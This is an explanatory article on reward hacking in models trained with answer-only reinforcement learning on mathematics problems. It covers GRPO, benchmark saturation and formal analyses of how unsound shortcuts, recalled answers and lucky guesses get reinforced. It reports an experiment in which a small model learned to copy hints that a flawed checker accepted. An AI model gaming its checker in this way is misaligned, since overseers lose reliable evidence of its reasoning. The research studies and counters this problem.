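# Reward hacking and benchmark saturation when models are trained only on the final answers of mathematics problems

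## How are models trained on the final answers of mathematics problems?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. Developers usually train a base model to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics problems, the score is usually 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this answer-only reward or outcome reward. It is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check replaces a human rating.

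*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) credits training on final answers with taking language models from poor results to saturation on two school competitions, AIME and HMMT, within a year. Saturation means that leading models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The paper also calls the reward an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning, because a model can reach the right number through a mistake. The competitions also check only the final answer, so a model that reached right answers through faulty reasoning would get the same reward and the same test score as one that reasoned correctly. Other evidence is therefore needed to tell whether a high-scoring model reasons correctly.

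### One problem, sixteen attempts

The 2023 American Mathematics Competitions included a question about a frog named Flora, who starts at 0 on the number line and keeps jumping to the right. Each jump, independently of the others, covers a distance of $m$ with probability $1/2^m$, so she jumps one unit half the time, two units a quarter of the time, and so on. Contestants had to find the probability that she ever lands on 10.

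The answer is 1/2. The jump that first brings Flora to 10 or past it starts some number of units $d$ short of 10. A jump covers at least $d$ units with probability $1/2^{d-1}$ and exactly $d$ units with probability $1/2^d$. The second probability is half the first for every $d$, so she lands on 10 with probability 1/2.

The settings below for training on this kind of question come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained two models, R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero is the purer case because it went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without first imitating worked solutions.

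The model first produces a group of 16 responses to the question. It picks each token (a word or a piece of one) partly at random, so the 16 differ. A program, the answer checker, then pulls out each final answer, which the model has to put in a fixed place such as a box, and compares it with the reference. The reward of response $i$ is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer matches the reference} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

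The correctness reward depends only on the final answer. DeepSeek-AI added a second reward, of equal weight, for putting the reasoning between designated tags, but it depends only on layout. Other recipes omit this format reward. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, used correctness alone, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder exploration.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses end in the right answer. The algorithm still has to work out which responses to make more likely, and by how much. R1-Zero's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the rest of its own group. The result is the response's advantage:

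$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $G$ is the size of the group, 16, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The mean reward $\bar r$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. In general, if a fraction $p$ of the group is right, a right response gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The advantage of a right response therefore grows as right responses become rarer, reaching +3.87 when only one of the 16 is right. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The variant of GRPO in *Reasoning Curriculum* discards such groups.

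*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid training a second large model just to estimate how well a response was going. In its answer-only form, GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. Suppose one of the four correct responses to Flora's problem argues that her jumps average two units, so in the long run she lands on half of all points, so the probability that she lands on 10 is 1/2. The first two statements are true, but the third does not follow from them, because a long-run average does not determine the probability at any particular point. The response is an unsupported correct answer, meaning one that the written reasoning does not establish. Each of its tokens gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as each token of the proof.

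The last step is the update itself. For each question GRPO adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. A positive advantage pushes $\rho_i$ up and a negative one pushes it down. The clipping removes the incentive to move $\rho_i$ further than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the direction of the push, and the last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Then the cycle starts again with new questions. R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps, each with 32 questions and so 512 responses. Over the run its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

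That score is a pass@1: the chance that a single response has the right final answer. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ responses does. Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), gave the usual way to estimate it. Draw $n$ responses, with $n$ at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

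and average over the questions. The fraction is the probability that $k$ responses, picked from the $n$ without replacement, are all wrong. For Flora's group, with 4 right out of 16, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is about 0.73. Plugging the observed 0.25 into the simpler formula $1-(1-0.25)^4$ would give 0.68, an instance of the consistent underestimate that Chen and colleagues warned about. The estimate also assumes that the $n$ responses are independent draws from the same model on the same question, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME at pass@1 and 90.0% at pass@64, so on some questions it found the right answer only now and then. Pass@k, like the reward, depends on final answers alone.

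### What the tests contain

The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) are contests for school students, run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). The two senior papers, the AMC 10 and AMC 12, each have 25 multiple-choice questions and last 75 minutes, according to the MAA's *AMC 10 / AMC 12 The Official Teacher's Manual* (2025). Each question has five options, so a blind guess is right a fifth of the time, and a solver can also work backwards from the options.

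Most AMC test sets for language models remove the answer options. In the contest, the student answered Flora's question by picking 1/2 from a list. The version in the AMC23 test set asks the model to write the probability as a fraction $m/n$ in lowest terms and give $m+n$, so the stored answer is 1 + 2 = 3. (A copy of the test set is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.) The mathematics is the same, but the answer is now a whole number that a program can easily match.

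Two of these converted sets circulate, and papers do not always make clear which one they used. AMC23 has about 40 questions, all from 2023. Hugging Face's *aimo-validation-amc* has 83, from the 2022 and 2023 AMC 12 exams. Its makers built it to check their progress while competing for the AI Mathematical Olympiad progress prize. They chose exams from after 2021 to avoid overlap with an older collection of training problems, and rewrote the questions to have whole-number answers. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, also offers a version that keeps the five options and covers 2022 to 2024, so an "AMC score" can refer to different questions in different formats.

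Strong AMC students go on to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which the MAA (2025) describes as a 15-question, three-hour exam. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so it needed no conversion. Practice exams such as the one in Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* use the same format. There are two AIME exams a year, so a full year's AIME is a 30-question test.

MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems, 5,000 of them reserved for testing. Answers may be numbers, algebraic expressions or tuples such as coordinates. *OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is larger and harder, with 8,476 problems in English and Chinese from olympiads and the Chinese college entrance exam. Of these, 6,142 are in mathematics and the rest are in physics. A program checks the 6,728 problems that have a definite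 answer. For an expression, it subtracts the reference from the model's answer and tests whether the difference is zero. He and colleagues left the other 1,748 problems, which require proofs, out of the automatic scoring because no accurate automatic method for grading proofs existed. More than half of the 8,476 problems come with images, so a score for a text-only model covers only part of the collection.

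| Test | Questions | Form of the answer | Weight of one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | about 40 | number | 2.5 points |
| aimo-validation-amc | 83 | whole number | 1.2 points |
| AIME, one year | 30 | whole number, 0 to 999 | 3.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | number, expression or tuple | 0.2 points |
| OlympiadBench | 6,728 with automatic scoring | number, expression, equation, tuple or interval | under 0.02 points |

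The last column matters when two models have similar scores, because a gap of nearly seven percentage points on one year's AIME can be a difference of only two questions.

### Why developers reward only the answer

A DeepMind team ran the first thorough comparison on a language task between rewarding final answers and supervising solution steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. In the answer-only arm, the team sampled 96 solutions per problem, trained the model on those with the right final answer, and repeated the process. GRPO, which was developed later, creates the same incentive. In the other arm, the model learned to imitate human-written solutions line by line.

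The answer-only and imitation models had similar error rates on final answers, at 23.5% and 22.3%. Answer-only training needed one to four tokens of human labelling per question, while imitation needed hundreds. Human raters then checked the working in 200 solutions per model, all with correct final answers, and found a wrong step in 19.8% of the answer-only solutions and 11.4% of the imitation ones. In one case, chosen for how bad its reasoning was, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks.

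The gap is less certain than it looks from those averages, because the raters often disagreed. The answer-only figure was 7.9% if both raters had to object before a solution counted as flawed, and 31.7% if one objection was enough. The same range for imitation was 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two overlap heavily. Uesato and colleagues also found that training against a learned reward model, a second network that scores solutions, lowered the error rate among solutions with correct answers to 5.5%, an early result in research on process rewards. They expected mathematics to be a mild case because a wrong step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding the answer indirectly rewards good steps.

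Answer-only reward also seemed hard to cheat, which was one reason DeepSeek-AI used it to train R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that neural reward models, whether they judge outcomes or steps, are open to exploitation during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes computing power and complicates the training process. A fixed rule that compares two answers has no such learned weaknesses. DeepSeek-AI had also tried rewarding steps and ran into three obstacles: a step is hard to define in general reasoning; its correctness is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale; and any model that does the judging can itself be exploited. The company also hypothesized that human ways of reasoning might limit what a model discovers, and that rewarding only the answer leaves the model free to find its own.

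Training on final answers restricted the subject matter. DeepSeek-AI's 26,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning ranged up to olympiad level but excluded proofs, because their correctness is difficult to determine. Much of the field accepted the same restriction, partly because it lacked an alternative. *Exploring the Limit of Outcome Reward for Learning Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) starts from the premise that right-or-wrong rewards are the only ones easily available for mathematics. It reports that models trained with them scored 94.0% on MATH-500 with 7 billion parameters and 95.0% with 32 billion. R1 scored 97.3%.

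### When does a right answer count as reward hacking?

DeepSeek-AI chose to reward only final answers partly to guard against reward hacking, but critics cite this kind of reward as a cause of it. Both can be right because they have different goals in mind.

In its everyday sense, reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the goal behind it fails to improve or gets worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the stricter half of this into a formal test. Call a way of behaving a policy, written $\pi$, and let $J(\pi)$ be the reward that the policy earns on average. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

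$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

The second policy scores higher on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward. Their example is a robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If its owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, although it leaves the house dirtier. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, no policy can beat another on the proxy while leaving the house dirtier, even though the reward still omits the kitchen.

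Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy passes the test only in trivial cases, such as when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Nearly every proxy is therefore hackable, so finding that a particular one is hackable shows that optimising it could lower the true reward, but doesn't establish whether training actually does.

For a mathematics model, the proxy is the checker's verdict. The true reward depends on what the test score is meant to measure, which could be at least three things: whether the model gives correct answers, whether its reasoning is sound (the steps follow from the problem and together establish the answer), or whether it can solve new problems. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 questions right, 65 of them by sound reasoning, while model B gets 80 of the same questions right, but only 55 by sound reasoning. Training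 that turned A into B would raise the reward by ten points while reducing the number of soundly reasoned answers by ten.

For someone who needs only correct final answers and can check them reliably, this is progress. With that goal, hacking requires the checker to accept a wrong answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) sets up the problem this way: the checker's reward is the proxy, correctness is the true return, and a hack is an incorrect response that passes the checker. With a perfect checker, the proxy and the goal coincide, so there is nothing to hack. DeepSeek-AI's defence holds under these conditions.

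If the goal is sound reasoning, A and B are the pair that the formal test describes, and the ten extra points are reward hacking. The flaw is in what the reward measures, since the answer checker worked correctly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates exploits of a flawed reward from exploits of a loosely built training environment, though it grants that the boundary is fuzzy. A bug in the environment needs to be repaired, but fixing a flawed reward means changing what the model is rewarded for, so a better answer checker would not help with Model B.

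The 100 questions do not settle how well either model would solve new problems. The shortcut based on Flora's average jump, for example, fails if she jumps either 1 or 3 units with equal probability. The average is still 2, so the shortcut still gives 1/2 for every point, but she can land on 2 only by making two 1-unit jumps in a row, which has probability 1/4. A model that had learned to rely on the shortcut would get this variant wrong, and training that strengthened the habit would have hurt the third goal as well as the second. Other loose habits, such as working out small cases and trusting the pattern, may work well on new problems. Uesato and colleagues also caution that written reasoning need not represent the model's internal process, so a gap in the written reasoning may not be a gap in the computation. Model B could do better or worse than Model A on new questions, and finding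 out would require questions that were not in either model's training data.

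## When does rewarding only the answer strengthen unsound reasoning?

An answer checker gives sound and unsound reasoning the same reward when both end in the right answer. Answer-only reward may still favour sound reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this argument for GRPO, under certain assumptions. But the theorem averages over all unsound reasoning, and some kinds of unsound reasoning reach the right answer often enough that GRPO strengthens them too.

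### Why sound reasoning gains on average

For a single question, let $p_c$ be the probability that a response contains sound reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the right final answer with probability $\alpha$, which may be a little below 1 because a model can, for instance, miscopy its result into the answer box. Unsound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\beta$.

Wen and colleagues assume that $\alpha > \beta$ because a base model has learned strong logical patterns from its training text, so correct working makes a correct answer more likely. They also assume that the group of responses is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values, and that it contains both right and wrong answers. To keep the algebra simple, they leave out GRPO's clipping and its penalty for drifting from the reference model.

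The proof starts from the average reward in the group,

$$\mu = p_c\,\alpha + (1-p_c)\,\beta.$$

Rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. A sound response earns $\alpha$ on average, which makes its expected advantage $(\alpha-\mu)/\sigma$. An unsound response earns $\beta$ on average, so its expected advantage is $(\beta-\mu)/\sigma$. Substituting for $\mu$ in the numerators gives

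$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{unsound}] = -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

Since $\alpha > \beta$, sound reasoning has a positive expected advantage and unsound reasoning a negative one. GRPO makes responses with positive advantages more likely, so Wen and colleagues conclude that $p_c$ rises throughout training. They expect the rise to speed up, because better reasoning should widen the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

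They also accept that the first assumption can fail. A base model may have a wrong bias that happens to produce the right answer, and GRPO could then reinforce the bias. In their own training run, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily, but flawed reasoning remained even on questions the model almost always answered correctly.

### Some unsound reasoning is reliable

The theorem compares sound reasoning with the average of all unsound reasoning, which can hide large differences between types such as wild guesses and memorised answers. Wen and colleagues do not separate these types, but a short calculation extends their result to any number of them.

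Let $h$ be a type's hit rate, the probability that a response of that type ends in the right answer. Let $a_1$ be the average advantage of a right response and $a_0$ that of a wrong one. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so $\mu a_1 + (1-\mu)a_0 = 0$. The expected advantage of a response of this type is then

$$h\,a_1 + (1-h)\,a_0 = (h-\mu)(a_1-a_0).$$

Because $a_1$ is larger than $a_0$, the result is positive exactly when $h > \mu$. GRPO therefore reinforces any type of reasoning whose hit rate exceeds the group's average, whether or not it is sound. The calculation works for any group of two or more, so the theorem's conclusion about signs does not depend on large groups either.

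In an invented example, the model recalls the answer from its training data in 10% of responses and adds working that does not establish it.

| Type of response | Share of samples | Hit rate | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 30% | 0.90 | +0.96 |
| Recalled answer | 10% | 0.95 | +1.06 |
| Other unsound reasoning | 60% | 0.10 | −0.66 |

The average reward is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.425$, and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The two unsound types together have a hit rate of only 0.22 and an expected advantage of −0.41, so the theorem's assumption and conclusion both hold. Recall nevertheless has the largest advantage of the three types, so GRPO encourages it more strongly, per response, than sound reasoning, even though it discourages unsound reasoning as a whole.

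The way of reasoning with the largest advantage does not always grow fastest. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO as a competition between "reasoning modes", or recurring ways of solving a question. Their basic version gives each mode one adjustable score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by the total. Common modes appear in more samples, so GRPO adjusts their scores more. With the numbers above, the share of sound reasoning would at first grow faster than the share of recall, even in proportion to its size. Rad and colleagues also analyse an update that penalises each step for moving away from the current policy. Under that update, a mode's proportional growth follows its advantage, so recall slowly gains on sound reasoning. Recall grows under both versions, at the expense of the 60% of responses that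 mostly fail.

Suppose training eventually removed those failing responses and left sound reasoning and recall in their original ratio of three to one. Accuracy would rise from 42.5% to about 91%. The share of unsound responses would fall from 70% to 25%, as the theorem predicts, but the share of recalled answers would rise from 10% to 25%.

The success rate a method needs in order to be reinforced also rises during training. A rule of thumb that works 60% of the time has a positive advantage while the group averages 42.5%, and a negative one once the average passes 60%. GRPO should therefore drop unreliable methods as the model improves and keep those that succeed about as often as sound reasoning does. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports a result consistent with this from an experiment with a faulty checker. When the checker always wrongly accepted a pattern, training could collapse,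 but when it accepted the pattern only half the time, the model stopped exploiting it.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on final answers and used a larger model to look for invalid steps in the correct responses. Accuracy rose, but the proportion of correct responses with a flaw stayed near 30%. They argue that flawed reasoning helps early in training, when the model can rarely produce a full solution, and holds it back later. The 30% figure depends on the larger model's judgement of what counts as a flaw, and a constant proportion does not show whether the same kinds of flaw persisted or new ones replaced them.

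How often a type of reasoning gets the right answer also varies between questions. The shortcut based on Flora's average jump is always right on her original question and always wrong on the variant with jumps of one or three units. GRPO compares each response only with others to the same question, so it would reinforce the shortcut on the original and penalise it on the variant. The overall effect would depend on how many training questions of each kind the model saw and how much training on one kind changed its responses to the other.

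Unsound reasoning reaches the right answer by luck more often on some tasks than on others. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses problems that require a chain of correct operations. In one setting, the chance that a faulty chain still ends in the right answer falls exponentially with the number of faulty steps, and answer-only reward teaches the correct steps efficiently. In a parity problem, which asks whether a count is odd or even, every wrong chain gives the right answer half the time, so a reward carries little information about the steps. By this reasoning, blind guesses should earn much less reward on an AIME question, which has a thousand possible answers, than on a question with five options. Having more possible answers would do little to prevent rewards for recalled answers or for a shortcut that is reliably right.

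### One lucky answer, or eight right ones

Averages over many groups can also hide what happens in a single group. Suppose a model samples eight responses to a hard question and only one is right, by luck. That response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or about +2.65, and each of the other seven gets about −0.38, even if one of them is a nearly complete solution with an arithmetic error in the last line.

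Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the exact effect of such a group. If $k$ of $G$ responses are right, the first GRPO step on the question is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{right}}$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the right responses more likely, and $\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same for the wrong ones. With one right response in eight, the whole step points towards that response and away from the other seven. The factor in front is 0.33, against a maximum of 0.5 when the group splits evenly. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, which squares the factor. A lone success then has 44% of the weight of an even split, compared with 66% in GRPO, so Dr. GRPO would learn relatively less from a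 lucky answer. It would also learn relatively less from a rare sound one.

Lucky answers can make up most of the rewarded responses even when the theorem's assumption holds by a wide margin. Suppose that on a hard question 5% of responses use sound reasoning and are right 80% of the time, while the other 95% are right 5% of the time. Sound reasoning is 16 times as likely to succeed, and in a large group its expected advantage is about +2.5, compared with −0.13 for unsound reasoning. But 54% of the right answers still come from unsound reasoning, because it is much more common. If a group has exactly one right answer, that answer is more likely than not to be lucky.

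Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) looked for this in practice in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*. They sampled responses from two 30-billion-parameter models, kept the first 90% of each response's reasoning and had the model finish it again several times. When the original response was short, correct and on a hard question, only 74% of the new endings gave the right answer. If the retained reasoning had already determined the answer, nearly all of the new endings should have been correct. Because a new ending can contain a new mistake, and the decisive step may have been in the final 10%, the other 26% doesn't measure how often the original answer was a lucky guess. Still, the result shows that GRPO assigns its full positive advantage to many responses whose answer was in doubt until near the end. The same test on incorrect responses found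 that a substantial fraction had been on a path to the right answer, and GRPO makes those responses less likely.

In the opposite case, the model has learned to answer the question. Once all eight responses are right, every advantage is zero, whether they contain proofs, recalled answers or the argument about Flora's average jump. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) calls this the vanishing-advantage problem. The reward on this question then no longer corrects flawed reasoning, though training on other questions may still change it, because the model uses the same parameters for every question.

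Groups without any disagreement are common. If a model solves a question with probability $p$, all $G$ responses agree with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At $p = 0.95$ and $G = 8$, this is about two groups in three. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solution rates, and got an average of 44% for groups of eight. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that 58.8% of the steps had no disagreement in a training run on MATH, also with groups of eight. The proportion rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. Both the 44% and the 58.8% include groups in which every response was wrong. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a widely used training recipe, found that the number of groups in which every response was correct kept growing. Its solution is to discard unanimous groups and sample more questions until the batch is full. This keeps unanimous groups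 from diluting the training signal, but it also drops questions from training when every response is correct, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tried to make such questions useful for training again. They kept only MATH problems that a model had solved in all eight attempts, then trained two small models on them. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score over eight tests from 28.2 to 28.9 for the smaller model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for the larger. Adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning, as judged by another language model, gave 30.0 for the smaller model, better than ordinary GRPO, and 38.2 for the larger, slightly worse. These tests score final outputs, so they don't show whether the reasoning became sounder.

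Their most successful method asked the model for deliberately wrong solutions and put two of them in each group of eight. This restores a contrast between right and wrong answers, and the averages rose to 31.5 and 41.2. But each of the six right responses gets the same advantage, +0.58, whether its reasoning is sound or unsound.

### When a shortcut is always right

If a shortcut and sound reasoning both always reach the right answer, their hit rates are the same. They then have identical advantages in every group, and the outcome depends on how the model's parameters link them. Moya and colleagues analyze this situation for a different error, an incorrect response that the checker accepts. Their proofs require only that the checker accept every correct response, so they still hold if "correct" means a right answer with sound reasoning and the error is a right answer without it. The paper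 does not make this substitution.

With the substitution, every response is sound and right ($S$), unsupported but right ($U$), or wrong ($W$), with probabilities $p_S$, $p_U$ and $p_W$. The model's accuracy is $p = p_S + p_U$, and the fraction of right answers that are unsupported is $q = p_U/p$. The analysis uses the log-odds $z = \ln(p_U/p_S)$, which rise exactly when $q$ does. It also uses a vector $s$ for each group, the gradient of the logarithm of that group's probability, which gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that probability fastest.

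Training moves the parameters along the gradient of the average reward, $g$. The log-odds then change at the rate $(s_U - s_S)\cdot g$. Because only right answers earn reward, $g = p[(1-q)s_S + q\,s_U]$. The three probabilities sum to 1, so $g$ also equals $-(1-p)s_W$. Combining the two expressions for $g$ gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_U - s_S)\cdot(s_S - s_W)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_U - s_S\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big].$$

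The fraction of unsupported answers grows when the sum of hack bias and leakage is positive. Hack bias is never negative. Unsupported answers contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, so the gradient favours them more as they become more common. Leakage is positive if the changes that make sound solutions more likely than wrong ones also make unsupported answers more likely than sound ones. It is negative if learning to avoid wrong answers tends to favour sound working, and can then outweigh hack bias.

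The equation assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes only the speed of learning when there is a single question.

A growing fraction of unsupported answers does not by itself meet the formal test for reward hacking, because sound answers can become more common at the same time. Moya and colleagues show that the true goal, here $p_S$, declines only when the shift towards errors outweighs the gain from higher accuracy:

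$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

In a simulation, a simple policy chose among fixed responses, and two thirds of its initial responses were accepted. When errors made up 10% of the accepted responses at the start, correctness rose throughout. When they made up 30%, correctness rose and then fell. When they made up 50%, it fell from the beginning.

The simplest case has one sound solution, one shortcut and one wrong answer, and Moya and colleagues include it as an example. Give each option its own score, $\theta_S$, $\theta_U$ and $\theta_W$, and let a softmax turn the scores into probabilities. Differentiating $p$ shows that training raises $\theta_S$ at the rate $p_S(1-p)$ and $\theta_U$ at the rate $p_U(1-p)$. The log-odds are $z = \theta_U - \theta_S$, so

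$$\frac{dz}{dt} = (1-p)(p_U - p_S).$$

The shortcut's share of the right answers grows exactly when the shortcut is already the more common of the two ($q > 1/2$). A shortcut that starts above one half therefore keeps growing, and one that starts below it keeps shrinking.

Moya and colleagues derive only the rate of change, but the equations can be solved further. Dividing each score's rate by the exponential of that score shows that $e^{-\theta_S} - e^{-\theta_U}$ stays constant during training. The sum of the three scores also stays constant. These two facts determine the probabilities at every level of accuracy. The table shows the results for a model that starts with 20% sound solutions, 30% shortcuts and 50% wrong answers.

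| Accuracy | Sound solutions | Shortcuts | Shortcut's share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| 85% | 28% | 57% | 67% |
| 95% | 25% | 70% | 73% |
| 99% | 17% | 82% | 83% |

Between 85% and 99% accuracy, the reward rises while the number of sound solutions falls by more than a third. If the goal is sound reasoning, this is reward hacking in the formal sense, even though the checker makes no mistakes and the shortcut is never more successful than the sound solution. If the model had started with 30% sound solutions and 20% shortcuts, the columns would be reversed and sound reasoning would have become dominant.

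Rad and colleagues find the same pattern with any number of equally successful modes. A mode's share of the right answers, $y_i$, grows when it exceeds the sum of all the squared shares, and in the long run the mode that was most common at the start wins. With two modes the threshold is one half, but with more, a mode can win without starting with a majority. For example, a shortcut at 40% would beat two different sound methods at 30% each, because the sum of squares is 0.34, which is below the shortcut's share and above the other two.

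It is uncertain how much of this applies to a real language model. Common modes become more common because of how a softmax with separate scores responds to gradients, and Moya and colleagues caution that a neural network may not behave this way. Under the update that penalises steps away from the current policy, two equally rewarded modes keep their original ratio. The model in the table would then reach 99% accuracy with about 40% of its solutions sound, twice the starting share. In both calculations, the reward does not push the model to replace a perfectly reliable shortcut with sound reasoning.

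### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that developers cannot, in general, detect the problem from the data that training produces, even with a complete record of every question, response, reward and parameter update.

Their argument compares a case in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are errors. Training is the same in both, with the same random choices, and the two runs begin with identical records. At each step, the model therefore samples the same response, the checker returns the same reward and the algorithm makes the same update, so the records stay identical. Any alarm computed from the record must go off in both cases or in neither, so its detection rate when errors exist equals its false-alarm rate when they do not.

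Knowing that some accepted responses are errors does not help to identify which ones. For any division of the accepted responses into correct ones and errors, training would leave the same record if the labels were swapped. A method that uses only this record would therefore give a response the same label in both cases, and be wrong in one of them. For the same reason, no automatic correction based on the record alone can be guaranteed to suppress errors rather than correct responses.

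The proof assumes an observer with no other knowledge about which responses are correct. But the record includes the text of the responses, and a mathematician who reads a proof can recognise a gap in it. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge can rule out some of the alternatives, in which case the impossibility argument may no longer apply. In mathematics training, rising rewards, accuracy curves and similar statistics therefore cannot show that the reasoning is sound, so a person or another model has to judge the working itself.

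Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses by obtaining a true label for each. The algorithm uses the audits to estimate the direction in parameter space that makes errors more likely, then subtracts it from the normal update. This subtraction alone could also slow the growth of correct responses, because correct responses and errors share parameters, so they first remove the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient. To a first approximation, accuracy as measured by the checker then grows as fast as before, and every reduction in errors becomes an equal gain in correct responses. They prove that errors decline if the audits cover all of them and the correction is stronger than the pressure from the reward.

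The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with a task designed to invite cheating. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the grading program checked only the last pair of the twelve-digit result. Every question included a hint with the correct last pair and at least one mistake in the other digits, so a copied hint passed the check. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. At that point, the program accepted 69.5% of the model's responses to the test questions, but 30.5% of all responses were correct, so 56% of the accepted responses were copied hints or other errors.

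| Training | Accepted by the checker | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO, auditing all accepted responses | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of them | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. Removing the part of the correction along the reward gradient mattered less than the audits. Without that step, the final figures were 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter. The step sped up learning. After five of the twenty rounds, the model with the full method answered 85.0% of a separate set of questions correctly, compared with 65.6% without the step.

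In the experiment, a modest number of reliable labels reversed severe reward hacking, but the researchers had taught the model to cheat and could compute every label exactly. Auditing mathematical reasoning would be harder, because someone has to decide whether each solution is sound, and DeepMind's raters often disagreed about that even on grade-school problems. Moya and colleagues note that inaccurate labels can weaken the correction, and their guarantee assumes that every label is accurate.

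## How often do correct answers rest on unsound reasoning?

Researchers cannot tell from training statistics whether the reasoning behind a correct answer is sound, so they have had people, and more recently other models, check it. Their estimates of the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning range from under 1% to 100%, depending on how hard the problems are, how strong the model is and what counts as a flaw.

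### What graders found in competition solutions

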